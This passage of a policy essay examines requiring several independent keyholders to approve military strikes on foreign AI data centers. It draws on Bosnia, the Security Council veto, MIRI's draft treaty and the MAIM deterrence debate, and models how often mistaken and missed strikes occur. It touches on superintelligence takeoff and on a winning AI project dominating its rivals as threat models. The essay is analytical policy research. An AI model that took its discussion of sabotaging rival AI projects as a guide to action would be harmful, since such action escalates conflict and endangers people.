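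NATO began bombing in the early hours of August 30. *Deliberate Force* (Owen 2000), the US Air Force's study of the campaign, treats the bombing as a decisive element in the outcome, alongside other military and political developments. A Croatian offensive had already broken Serb forces in neighboring Croatia, and American negotiators were pressing for a settlement. The parties reached a peace agreement in November.

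### Was the dual key to blame?

Many of those involved blamed the arrangement itself. Smith, Akashi and others met in The Hague twenty years later, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015) records that the participants agreed the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response. The timeline supports them. Separate chains of command, different vocabularies and vague triggers delayed the response by hours, which was all the time the Serbs needed.

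Others at the same meeting blamed the policy. Carl Bildt, the European Union's former negotiator, called it "unserious, pretend policy", and the UN official Shashi Tharoor said that the mission had lacked a clear mandate and the political will to enforce one. Kofi Annan, who ran UN peacekeeping during the crisis and was Secretary-General by 1999, largely agreed in the UN report. He wrote that he and his colleagues had been deeply reluctant to bomb. They feared that the UN would enter the war, that they would be unable to stop NATO once it began bombing, that aid deliveries would suffer and that the Serbs would take revenge on peacekeepers.

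*Responsibility of Command* (Bucknam 2003), a study by an American air force officer, also traces the problem to the governments above the commanders. The governments could not agree whether to keep the peace, enforce it or coerce the Serbs, so they sent conflicting instructions and left generals to weigh the mission against the risk to their troops. When a mission seemed unlikely to achieve much, the generals usually gave more weight to the risk. The UN's army generals and NATO's senior airmen also disagreed about what bombing could achieve.

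The second explanation fits the evidence better, although the first accounts for some of the delay. UN officers stopped the requests of July 6 and 8 before they reached NATO, so NATO did not refuse them. Giving NATO the only key might not have helped much, because Britain, France and the Netherlands had soldiers on the ground and could have restrained the bombers through their seats on NATO's council, which works by consensus.

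August 1995 is the best available test. The rule still required one UN key and one NATO key, but both organizations turned theirs on the day of the market attack. The holder of the UN's key, the exposure of UN soldiers and the aims of governments had all changed within a few weeks, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But the case shows that a 2-of-2 rule can block nearly all strikes in one month and very few in the next.

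The UN's key was also meant to prevent mistaken attacks, but there is little evidence from Bosnia of how well it did so. The UN depended on its members for intelligence, and Annan complained that they were reluctant to share secrets with such an open organization. An international keyholder asked to judge a suspected training run would face the same problem, and the evidence would be far more secret than a tank's position.

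### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council already holds a legal key to the use of force. Under the UN Charter, states may use force in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Council's authorization. Authorization takes nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. Abstentions aside, Shamir's secret sharing could reproduce this rule exactly, with seven shares for each permanent member, one for each of the ten others, and a threshold of 39. The five permanent members and any four others hold 39 shares, but if one permanent member refuses, the other fourteen members hold only 38.

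The United States and China lead the development of advanced AI, and either could veto a strike on itself in the UN Security Council. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on the use of force. The veto would also protect sites in other countries, where American companies own many of the large clusters. As a keyholder, the Council could therefore authorize a strike only on a project that no permanent member wanted to protect.

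The same difficulty arose in June 1946, when the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN for an international authority to control dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to reactors. He added the condition that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Baruch wanted punishment to be swift and certain, and he thought that letting violators veto it would make the rest of the plan worthless.

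Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which Baruch built his plan, thought the condition was a mistake because punishing a great power for building bombs would mean war under any voting rule, and the demand would almost certainly put off the Soviet Union. The earlier report had relied on warning instead. If the authority spread its plants among several countries, a government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions, and the others would have plants of their own and time to respond.

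The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto and proposed banning and destroying atomic weapons before setting up controls. It also had reason to distrust a plan that let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the scheme was pointless without the Soviet Union. Acheson's objection applies equally to AI, because abolishing China's vote on a strike against China would make the strike easier to authorize without making it any safer.

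Diplomats have since found a narrower way around the veto. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lifted UN sanctions, but if a participating state complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections. An expiring license for AI chips differs from an order to stop in the same way, because the chips must stop unless someone renews the license. Using such a procedure for air strikes would be much more dangerous, because governments can lift mistaken sanctions but can't undo a mistaken strike. The permanent members would also have to accept the procedure, and they are unlikely to do so for attacks on themselves.

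### A draft treaty with one key for force

The most detailed attempt to settle these matters for AI is a draft international agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The agreement, to be led by the United States and China, is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. It measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times the upper limit.

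Each of the two powers can thus veto fairly modest training runs, and the agreement's council decides by consensus. But Article XII lets a single state take "Protective Actions" against a project that it has credible evidence is heading for superintelligence, whether or not the project's host has joined the agreement. These actions can include cyber sabotage and military attacks on AI hardware, and the council reviews them only afterwards.

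The draft's main justification is that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so stopping it counts as self-defense, and that the danger could develop too fast to wait. Requiring consensus would also give a violator on the council the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. Under the draft, an action must be necessary and proportionate, and it should be a last resort after measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. The other members promise not to treat a proper action as aggression, but a government whose data center had just been destroyed might find that promise hard to keep.

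For less urgent disputes, the draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern about its compliance and five days to clarify the matter. Whether that is fast enough depends on the size of the cluster. A modern AI chip can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, so a run's length is its total number of operations divided by that rate and by the number of chips:

| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
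|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft's limit) | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 29 days |

Five days to reply is reasonable for a small hidden cluster, or for a very large run on a very large cluster. But an owner with 100,000 chips could finish a run that exceeds the legal limit before its first reply was due. The limit is deliberately low, so a run that exceeds it would not necessarily produce anything dangerous, and the other states would probably still have time to investigate.

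Article XII amounts to a 1-of-*n* rule, under which the state most inclined to attack decides for everyone. Suppose five states could carry out a strike and, as in the earlier examples, each would independently approve 10 percent of false sites and 90 percent of real ones. The chance that at least one would attack a given false site is 41 percent. If the treaty required a second state's consent, that chance would fall to 8 percent, and the five would miss about one real site in 2,000. Even if each state also refused, for unrelated reasons, 30 percent of the requests it would otherwise approve, they would miss about 7 percent of real sites.

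These figures overstate the protection a second key gives, since the states would share some evidence and some of them would be allies. They still suggest that the draft gives up a lot of protection for a little speed. An exception could apply when no other state, not counting the accused, can reply in time. Review after a strike is a weak substitute for a second key. Less than two weeks after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, with American support, but Israel faced no sanctions and the reactor remained in ruins.

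The draft would also recreate one of the problems in Bosnia. Inspectors stationed in a rival's data centers would be within that rival's reach, as the peacekeepers were. To protect them, their government might refuse to authorize a justified strike, and pulling them out would warn the rival. The UN withdrew its weapons inspectors from Iraq shortly before the American bombing of December 1998 and again before the invasion of 2003.

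### When a rival's key makes sense

No state would give its rival a veto over a strike on the rival's own data center, because the rival would always use it. But a rival can usefully hold a key to a joint off-switch for its own hardware, or to a strike on a third party.

The United States and China could agree that neither would attack an AI project in a third country without the other's consent. Their intelligence services don't share sources, and each country would be glad to expose the other's mistakes. If both judged from their own evidence that a site was dangerous, their agreement would be a much stronger sign of danger than agreement between the United States and Britain, which share intelligence. Joint consent would also make either power less likely to mistake the attack for the start of a wider war.

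Washington and Beijing would have to reveal secrets about how they monitor foreign computing to persuade each other to approve a strike. Each would probably also protect its friends. Washington would refuse a strike on a British project, and Beijing might refuse one on a project in a country it wanted to keep on its side. Both also want to avoid a third competitor, which could lead them to approve an attack on a harmless project. Independent evidence would not protect against this shared motive, so the countries most likely to be targeted would have good reason to oppose the arrangement.

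### A body that certifies facts

An international body could help by examining a suspect site and reporting that a prohibited training run was under way, that none was, or that it could not tell. Governments would still decide what to do. The body would need technical staff and access to sites, but its members would not vote on using force, so they would not have to agree on whether a strike was wise, legal or worth the risk.

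Iraq is the best-known test of such a body. On March 7, 2003, Hans Blix, who led the UN's weapons inspectors, told the Security Council that they had looked into the alleged mobile production sites, the biological weapons trucks described by the defector Curveball, and found no evidence of prohibited activities. They had found food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment. The inspectors' evidence was independent and proved correct, but no rule required anyone to wait for it, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

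A state could constrain itself further by making its own procedure depend on the report. The president might have to obtain the body's finding and answer it in writing, as with the technical assessor. Alternatively, the president might lose an ally's consent by striking a site that the inspectors had cleared. The rule would also have to cover refused inspections, so that the accused state could not block a strike by keeping the inspectors out.

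An owner's refusal to admit inspectors is evidence that a site is real, but not strong evidence. Take 1,000 suspect sites again, of which 50 are real. Suppose the owners of 80 percent of the false sites admit inspectors, but the owners of only 10 percent of the real ones do. The closed sites would then be 45 real ones and 190 false ones, so each would have a 19 percent chance of being real, up from 5 percent before the refusal. The owners of the false ones would be protecting only trade secrets or military work. A president who judged the closed sites with the usual accuracy would approve strikes on about 41 real sites and 19 false ones. Inspections help mostly by clearing innocent sites. Without them, the same president would approve strikes on 45 real sites and 95 false ones.

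A body without a key can still come under pressure from both sides. On June 12, 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, though it had been preparing for much longer. The agency's director said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Iran nevertheless accused the agency of paving the way for the attack and suspended cooperation with it. If an inspection report can help justify bombing, some data center owners will decide it is safer to keep inspectors out.

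The inspectors' job would also be harder than at a nuclear plant, where enriched uranium leaves physical traces. Training leaves none on a chip, so the body would need records from the chips, which requires the owner's cooperation and hardware that both sides trust.

The United States and China met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024 and began a new round of talks in 2026. A certifying body would be an ambitious goal for them. They could start with something smaller, such as a shared list of large clusters and an agreed test of whether inspectors can tell training from inference. Each country could try the test on one of its own data centers.

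## Whether added keys weaken deterrence

Each party whose consent is required can stop a strike, and a rival that counts on a refusal has less reason to hold back. How much this weakens deterrence depends on what the rival expects to happen if it starts a dangerous training run and what it expects if it doesn't.

### The deterrence condition

Let *B* be what the rival expects to gain from a dangerous training run and *C* what it would lose in a strike. Let *g* be the chance of a strike if it goes ahead and *f* the chance of a strike if it abstains. Going ahead is worth *B* − *gC* to the rival. Abstaining is worth −*fC*, because a mistaken strike could still hit it. The rival does better by abstaining when

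(*g* − *f*) × *C* > *B*

Deterrence depends on the gap between *g* and *f*, so mistaken strikes weaken it just as missed strikes do. Raising *f* by ten percentage points narrows the gap as much as lowering *g* by ten. If a state were certain to bomb its rival's largest data center regardless of how the rival used its chips, the threat would give the rival no reason to restrain that use.

The figures that follow are illustrative. They assume the keyholders from the earlier examples, who judge independently and approve strikes on 90 percent of real sites and 10 percent of false ones.

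| Rule | *g* | *f* | Gap | *C* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 × *B* |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.94 | 1.06 × *B* |
| 3-of-3 | 72.9% | 0.1% | 0.73 | 1.37 × *B* |

The 2-of-3 rule deters better than a single key because it produces fewer mistaken strikes and fewer missed runs. The 3-of-3 rule almost eliminates mistaken strikes, but it misses so many real runs that it deters slightly less than a single key.

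Now suppose that, like the ally in the earlier example, each of the three also turns down 30 percent of otherwise acceptable requests for unrelated reasons. Each then approves 63 percent of real sites and 7 percent of false ones:

| Rule, with unrelated refusals | Gap | *C* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 0.56 | 1.8 × *B* |
| 2-of-3 | 0.68 | 1.5 × *B* |
| 3-of-3 | 0.25 | 4.0 × *B* |
| A president without such refusals, plus either of two keyholders with them | 0.76 | 1.3 × *B* |

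All of these gaps are smaller than 0.80, the gap for a president who never refuses for such reasons. The 2-of-3 gap exceeds 0.80 only if each keyholder's rate of unrelated refusals is below about 19 percent. If the three keyholders always refuse on the same occasions, because they object to the same war, the 3-of-3 gap is 0.51 instead of 0.25, and the 2-of-3 gap hardly changes.

Both tables assume that the keyholders review every site. Suppose instead that spies detect only 60 percent of dangerous runs, and that a rival that abstains has a 20 percent chance of coming under suspicion. Without unrelated refusals, the gaps are 0.52 for one key, 0.58 for 2-of-3 and 0.44 for 3-of-3. Poor detection reduces the one-key gap by 0.28, about four times the reduction from moving from one key to 3-of-3 when detection is perfect.

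### What a strike takes away

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in 2025 that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as it would if a rival destroyed it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes this objection in its defense of MAIM.

The condition changes slightly if the rival keeps *B* only when nobody strikes and loses *D* in chips, buildings and lives from any strike, correct or mistaken. The rival then abstains when (*g* − *f*) × *D* exceeds (1 − *g*) × *B*. If *D* is zero, the threat fails unless a strike is certain, because a rival that goes ahead risks only a prize it would have given up by abstaining. *D* must exceed 13 percent of *B* with one key, 3 percent under 2-of-3 and 37 percent under 3-of-3. Under 3-of-3 with the unrelated refusals, *D* must be three times *B*.

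MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives reasons to expect a low *D*. Developers can restore saved copies, and Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games it describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, though more slowly. The essay concludes that deterring a state that expects world dominance would probably require threatening targets outside the AI project, with a much higher risk of escalation.

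Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. A rival that expects sabotage must spend money on protection instead of research, and one that ignores warnings and fortifies its sites reveals its intentions. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow a project, but in making it they concede that the threat may not deter rivals.

*B* also depends on belief. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival whose forces are well prepared. A government that agreed with him would expect less from winning the race, so a weaker threat would deter it, but it would also have less reason to bomb a foreign data center.

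### Threats and assurances

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person also believes stopping will keep them safe. Belief in the threat corresponds to a high *g*, and belief in the assurance to a low *f*. The political scientist Reid Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" between the two. Anything a state does to make its threat convincing, such as moving bombers within range, can make its promise to hold fire less so.

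Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, also argues that reassurance can't be separated from deterrence, because a government decides whether to attack by comparing war with the peace it expects. He cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

A rival may also fear that *f* includes deliberate strikes on harmless sites. China might suspect that an American president would bomb a harmless cluster to keep the American lead. Suppose Chinese leaders think the president would approve 95 percent of strikes on real sites and 30 percent of strikes on harmless ones. If the president decides alone, the gap is 0.65. If the strike also needs the consent of either of two independent keyholders with the usual accuracy, the gap rises to 0.88, because the chance of a strike on a real site falls from 95 to about 94 percent while the chance of one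 on a harmless site falls from 30 to about 6 percent. Added keys therefore help deterrence most when the rival believes the threat but distrusts the leader.

Schelling also argued that a threat is more convincing when the person making it can't back down, as when a negotiator has burned the bridge behind him. By that logic, multi-key rules weaken a threat because each added keyholder is another person who can block the strike. A state whose rivals already doubt its resolve would lose more deterrence than the examples suggest, because announcing a new veto would confirm their doubts.

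### Second centres of decision

Britain and France used additional decision makers to strengthen a threat. During the Cold War, Soviet leaders might have gambled that no American president would risk New York to save Hamburg. British governments called Britain a "second centre of decision" and argued that its independent nuclear force made this gamble harder, because Moscow would also have to predict what a separate government would do when its own survival was at stake. The French general André Beaufre argued in the 1960s that several independent centers would leave an aggressor less sure of what to expect. NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept still credits the allies' separate centres of decision-making with "complicating the calculations of potential adversaries".

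Each of these governments could launch nuclear weapons on its own, whereas a multi-key rule lets each key holder block a strike. If each of three governments had a 40 percent chance of answering an invasion with nuclear weapons, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so was 78 percent. Mistakes seemed a smaller problem, since it would have been hard to believe wrongly that a large invasion of Western Europe was under way. Even so, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara complained in 1962 that limited nuclear forces operating independently were dangerous and lacked credibility.

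For data centers, where mistakes are much easier to make, a 1-of-3 rule has a *g* of 99.9 percent and an *f* of 27.1 percent. The gap between them is 0.73, the same as under 3-of-3. With the unrelated refusals included, the gap is 0.75 under 1-of-3 and 0.68 under 2-of-3, because 1-of-3 needs only one willing government. A government that cared only about deterring its rival might therefore prefer a rule that lets any one key holder authorize a strike to a rule that requires several to agree. With those refusals included, it would have to accept strikes on about 20 percent of the harmless sites that came up for a decision, compared with 1.4 percent under 2-of-3. The draft treaty that lets any one state strike a forbidden AI project involves the same tradeoff.

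### What the keyholders would enforce

Keyholders can't vote on whether a state has crossed a line until that line is defined. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. They also think a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold.

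Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, answer that AI development has no equivalent of an unmistakable missile launch. A developer can automate its research gradually, without any single step that seems worth a war. MIRI calls recursion about the latest line anyone could choose, because at that point little would separate ordinary software work from a decisive advantage. Wildeford and Delaney also argue that MAIM is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

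Arnold doubts that spies could supply the missing information. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites, and the access that reveals a rival's progress can also be used to steal it. He fears a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to do so. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, even doubts that there will be a threshold to detect. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers absolute dominance.

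Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on one another and prepare sabotage even without any doctrine, and that inspections and agreed steps for escalating sabotage would make this less dangerous. They have a point about the spying. But Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned that a standing mutual threat could itself create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and agreeing on the steps doesn't remove that danger.

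A vague line may be useful against a rival, but it also lets each keyholder apply a different standard, a problem mostly overlooked in the debate over MAIM. One keyholder might consent when AI systems write most of a laboratory's code, while another might consent only when no human directs the research. Their refusals would then reflect their politics more than the evidence, and the gap would shrink as it did in the example with unrelated refusals. The keyholders therefore need a precise private standard, even if the public threat stays vague.

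MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which would be easier to check. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large sites, though he expects chips to spread and developers to get better at training across scattered clusters. But such a line can also forbid a great deal of harmless work. Keyholders could all agree that a cluster was over the limit and approve its destruction even if it only served chatbots.

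Keyholders would also have to weigh retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that a rival can deter a strike by threatening to respond. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects become very resistant to hacking and sabotage, MAIM would rest on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Cautious keyholders would be most likely to refuse missile strikes.

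### How much delay a key can cost

Nuclear deterrence can withstand a slow decision to retaliate if enough weapons survive the first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to compare a nuclear first strike with a race to AGI. Leaving aside the cost of preparing it, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (1 − π) × *D* / π, where π is the chance of disarming the other side and *D* is the damage from its retaliation. If π is 10 percent, the prize must be more than nine times the damage. In the model's AGI race, the loser can't retaliate because the winner dominates it in every field. If this is right, consent to a strike is useless once the winner has built AGI.

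Even a less dramatic winner would be hard to stop after training. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. No state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

Estimates of the time available range from minutes to years. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, and they cite an estimate of days to weeks from David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM. Arnold takes seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff in minutes, hours or days. The length of an ordinary training run is easier to estimate. The run in the earlier example takes 29 days on 100,000 chips. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given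 capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After one year, the same chips could reach the same capability in half a day to ten days, though developers have usually used such savings to build more capable models.

A simple model shows when delay outweighs better judgment. Suppose the threatening state is equally likely to notice the effort on any day of the effort, and strikes as soon as enough keyholders consent. One keyholder takes a day to decide, while three under a 2-of-3 rule take five days because they have to examine the evidence separately. Delay doesn't reduce mistaken strikes, because there is no deadline for striking a harmless site.

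| Length of the run or research effort | Gap with one key, one day | Gap with 2-of-3, five days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 28 days | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 14 days | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 7 days | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The two rules deter equally well at about four weeks. The case for a 2-of-3 rule is therefore good if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about speed and poor if Abecassis is. Detecting the effort sooner would help both rules, and keyholders who had followed a site for months could decide much faster than those who first heard of it in an emergency meeting. If Mazarr is right that progress is gradual, keyholders will have plenty of time but may never agree that it is time to strike.

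### Pressure on the weakest keyholder

A rival can try to block a strike by frightening, bribing or delaying the keyholders. Under a 3-of-3 rule, it needs to stop only one of them and can pick the easiest target. If it succeeds, the gap *g* falls to zero. Under a 2-of-3 rule, if a rival captures one keyholder, the other two can still authorize a strike if both agree. In that case *g* falls from 0.94 to 0.80, the same as with a single honest key.

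This difference also affects how much a bribe is worth. Suppose a strike would cost the rival $20 billion. Under 3-of-3, controlling one key removes a 72.9 percent chance of that loss, so the rival could sensibly spend up to $14.6 billion on a bribe. Under 2-of-3, controlling one key only reduces the chance of a strike from 97.2 to 81 percent, which is worth $3.2 billion. The rival would need a second key to be safe, and approaching more keyholders increases the risk of exposure.

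Governments would probably use open pressure rather than bribery. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defense system, China stopped group tours to the country and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets of Lotte, the company that provided the site. In October 2017 South Korea announced that it was not considering further deployments. The pressure secured that limit, but the first system stayed. Getting an ally to withhold approval for a strike would be easier, because the ally would only have to do nothing. Iran's threats against British bases and the Serbs' use of UN hostages in Bosnia are harsher examples of such pressure.

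Keeping individual votes secret offers some protection against bribery. With an anonymous threshold signature, a keyholder under a 2-of-3 rule could take the rival's bribe to refuse, consent anyway, and claim that the other two authorized the strike. Rivals pay less for votes they can't check. This protection fails under a 3-of-3 rule, because a strike proves that everyone consented.

Choosing keyholders with different interests would help too. Two allies that both depend on exports to China might yield to the same trade threat, whereas pressuring a legislature and an ally would take separate campaigns. The threatening state could also promise exposed keyholders air defenses or compensation, but if it offered these only to keyholders who consent, it would also be buying their votes.

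### Faster rules and weaker vetoes

*Consent in advance* saves time, and it is less risky if it settles only the political question. Keyholders could decide before a crisis whether they would ever support a strike on a specified kind of run, then vote during the crisis only on whether the site is running one. If this removed the unrelated refusals, the 2-of-3 gap would rise from 0.68 back to 0.94. But a new prime minister might not feel bound by a predecessor's promise. Publishing the conditions also carries a risk, because an explicit red line lets an opponent safely come right up to it, as Mueller warns in Kreps and colleagues.

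*Counting silence* as an answer prevents a missing keyholder from holding up the decision. If each keyholder has a 20 percent chance of being out of reach, a 2-of-3 rule that counts silence as no approves 81 percent of strikes on real sites and 1.8 percent of strikes on false ones. Counting silence as yes raises those rates to 98 percent and 19 percent. The gap between the two rates is 0.79 either way, so both versions deter equally well, but counting silence as no leads to about a tenth as many mistaken strikes. Silence should therefore mean no under this rule, unless a rival can cut the keyholders' communications at will. Such a rival could block any strike, whereas jamming the lines would only make a strike more likely if silence meant yes.

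NATO often treats silence as agreement, adopting a proposal unless a member objects before a deadline. In February 2003, France, Belgium and Germany blocked a plan to prepare Turkey's defenses before the Iraq war by objecting in time. The allies then moved the plan to a committee on which France did not sit, and approved it there. When members can choose which committee decides, fewer of them may hold a veto than it appears.

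*A delay in place of a veto* would let an objecting keyholder hold up the strike for, say, three days but not stop it. In the timing model, a three-day delay loses about 3 percent of the strikes on a 90-day run and 21 percent of those on a 14-day research effort, and a bribed keyholder could do no more damage than that. But a delay prevents a mistaken strike only if someone uses the time to find new evidence or the president changes course. It also gives a forewarned owner three more days to copy the weights elsewhere.

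*An emergency exception* would let the president act alone when waiting might be fatal, with a review afterward. Its weakness is that the president decides what counts as an emergency. If administrations used the exception in half of all cases, and the president judged no better than any other keyholder, the 2-of-3 rule's mistaken approvals would rise from 2.8 to 6.4 percent. Presidents would also be most tempted to use it when a sudden breakthrough left little time to check the evidence. A narrower exception could apply only if too few keyholders replied within a fixed number of hours of receiving the file. Each use could also automatically suspend the exception until the reviewers restored it, which would give the review some force.

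*A recall key for any one holder* would have suited the officer who doubted the target in Belgrade. But it turns a 2-of-3 rule into a 3-of-3 rule, so the gap falls from 0.94 to 0.73, and the rival again needs to capture only one person. The rule could allow recall only on evidence that arrived after the vote. Or it could let one holder turn the aircraft around once, after which any two could send them again. The second option keeps the 2-of-3 threshold but delays the strike and probably loses surprise.

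Different attacks could also require different numbers of keys. Covert sabotage that slows a training run might require two, while a missile strike might require four. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited interference to serve as a warning, and a low threshold would let officials send that warning quickly. But it would also encourage them to describe a serious attack as a minor one.

### Secret keys and announced keys

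If the rival doesn't know the keys exist, it will expect the president to decide alone and behave as if the gap were 0.80. A 3-of-3 rule with frequent unrelated refusals has a true gap of 0.25, so hiding it works as a bluff until someone leaks it. Hiding a 2-of-3 rule with few such refusals weakens deterrence, because the rival never learns that the rule makes abstaining safer and going ahead more dangerous. Governments would therefore tend to announce strong rules and hide weak ones. A rival that suspected hidden keys might work this out and conclude that the rule was weak.

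*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar division for deterring attacks on American AI, with a detailed classified policy for officials and a shorter, deliberately less specific public position. The government could do the same with keys by announcing that a strike requires several independent consents, including one from outside the executive branch, without naming the keyholders. The rival would find the keyholders harder to pressure, but it would also have less reason to believe they exist.

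Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the related problem of how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that a promise made now may not hold once the country would gain far more by breaking it, or once its leaders or their intentions change. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited.

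Announced keys face the same doubts, and a new president can cancel an executive order on their first day in office. Keys held by a legislature or an ally are somewhat more reassuring, because the president can't replace those keyholders and they can protest publicly if someone bypasses them. Patell and Guest's strongest category is the *foreclosure guarantee*, an action that makes the feared conduct very difficult or impossible. Few allied keys would qualify, because there would usually be another way to attack.

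Mazarr proposes that the United States and China reassure each other more directly by formally pledging not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that the two trust each other too little for pledges to be enough, and relies mainly on making societies and AI systems able to withstand attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience over an all-out race. A state that expected to survive its rival's success would feel less need to strike within days, and could give its keyholders more time to examine the evidence.
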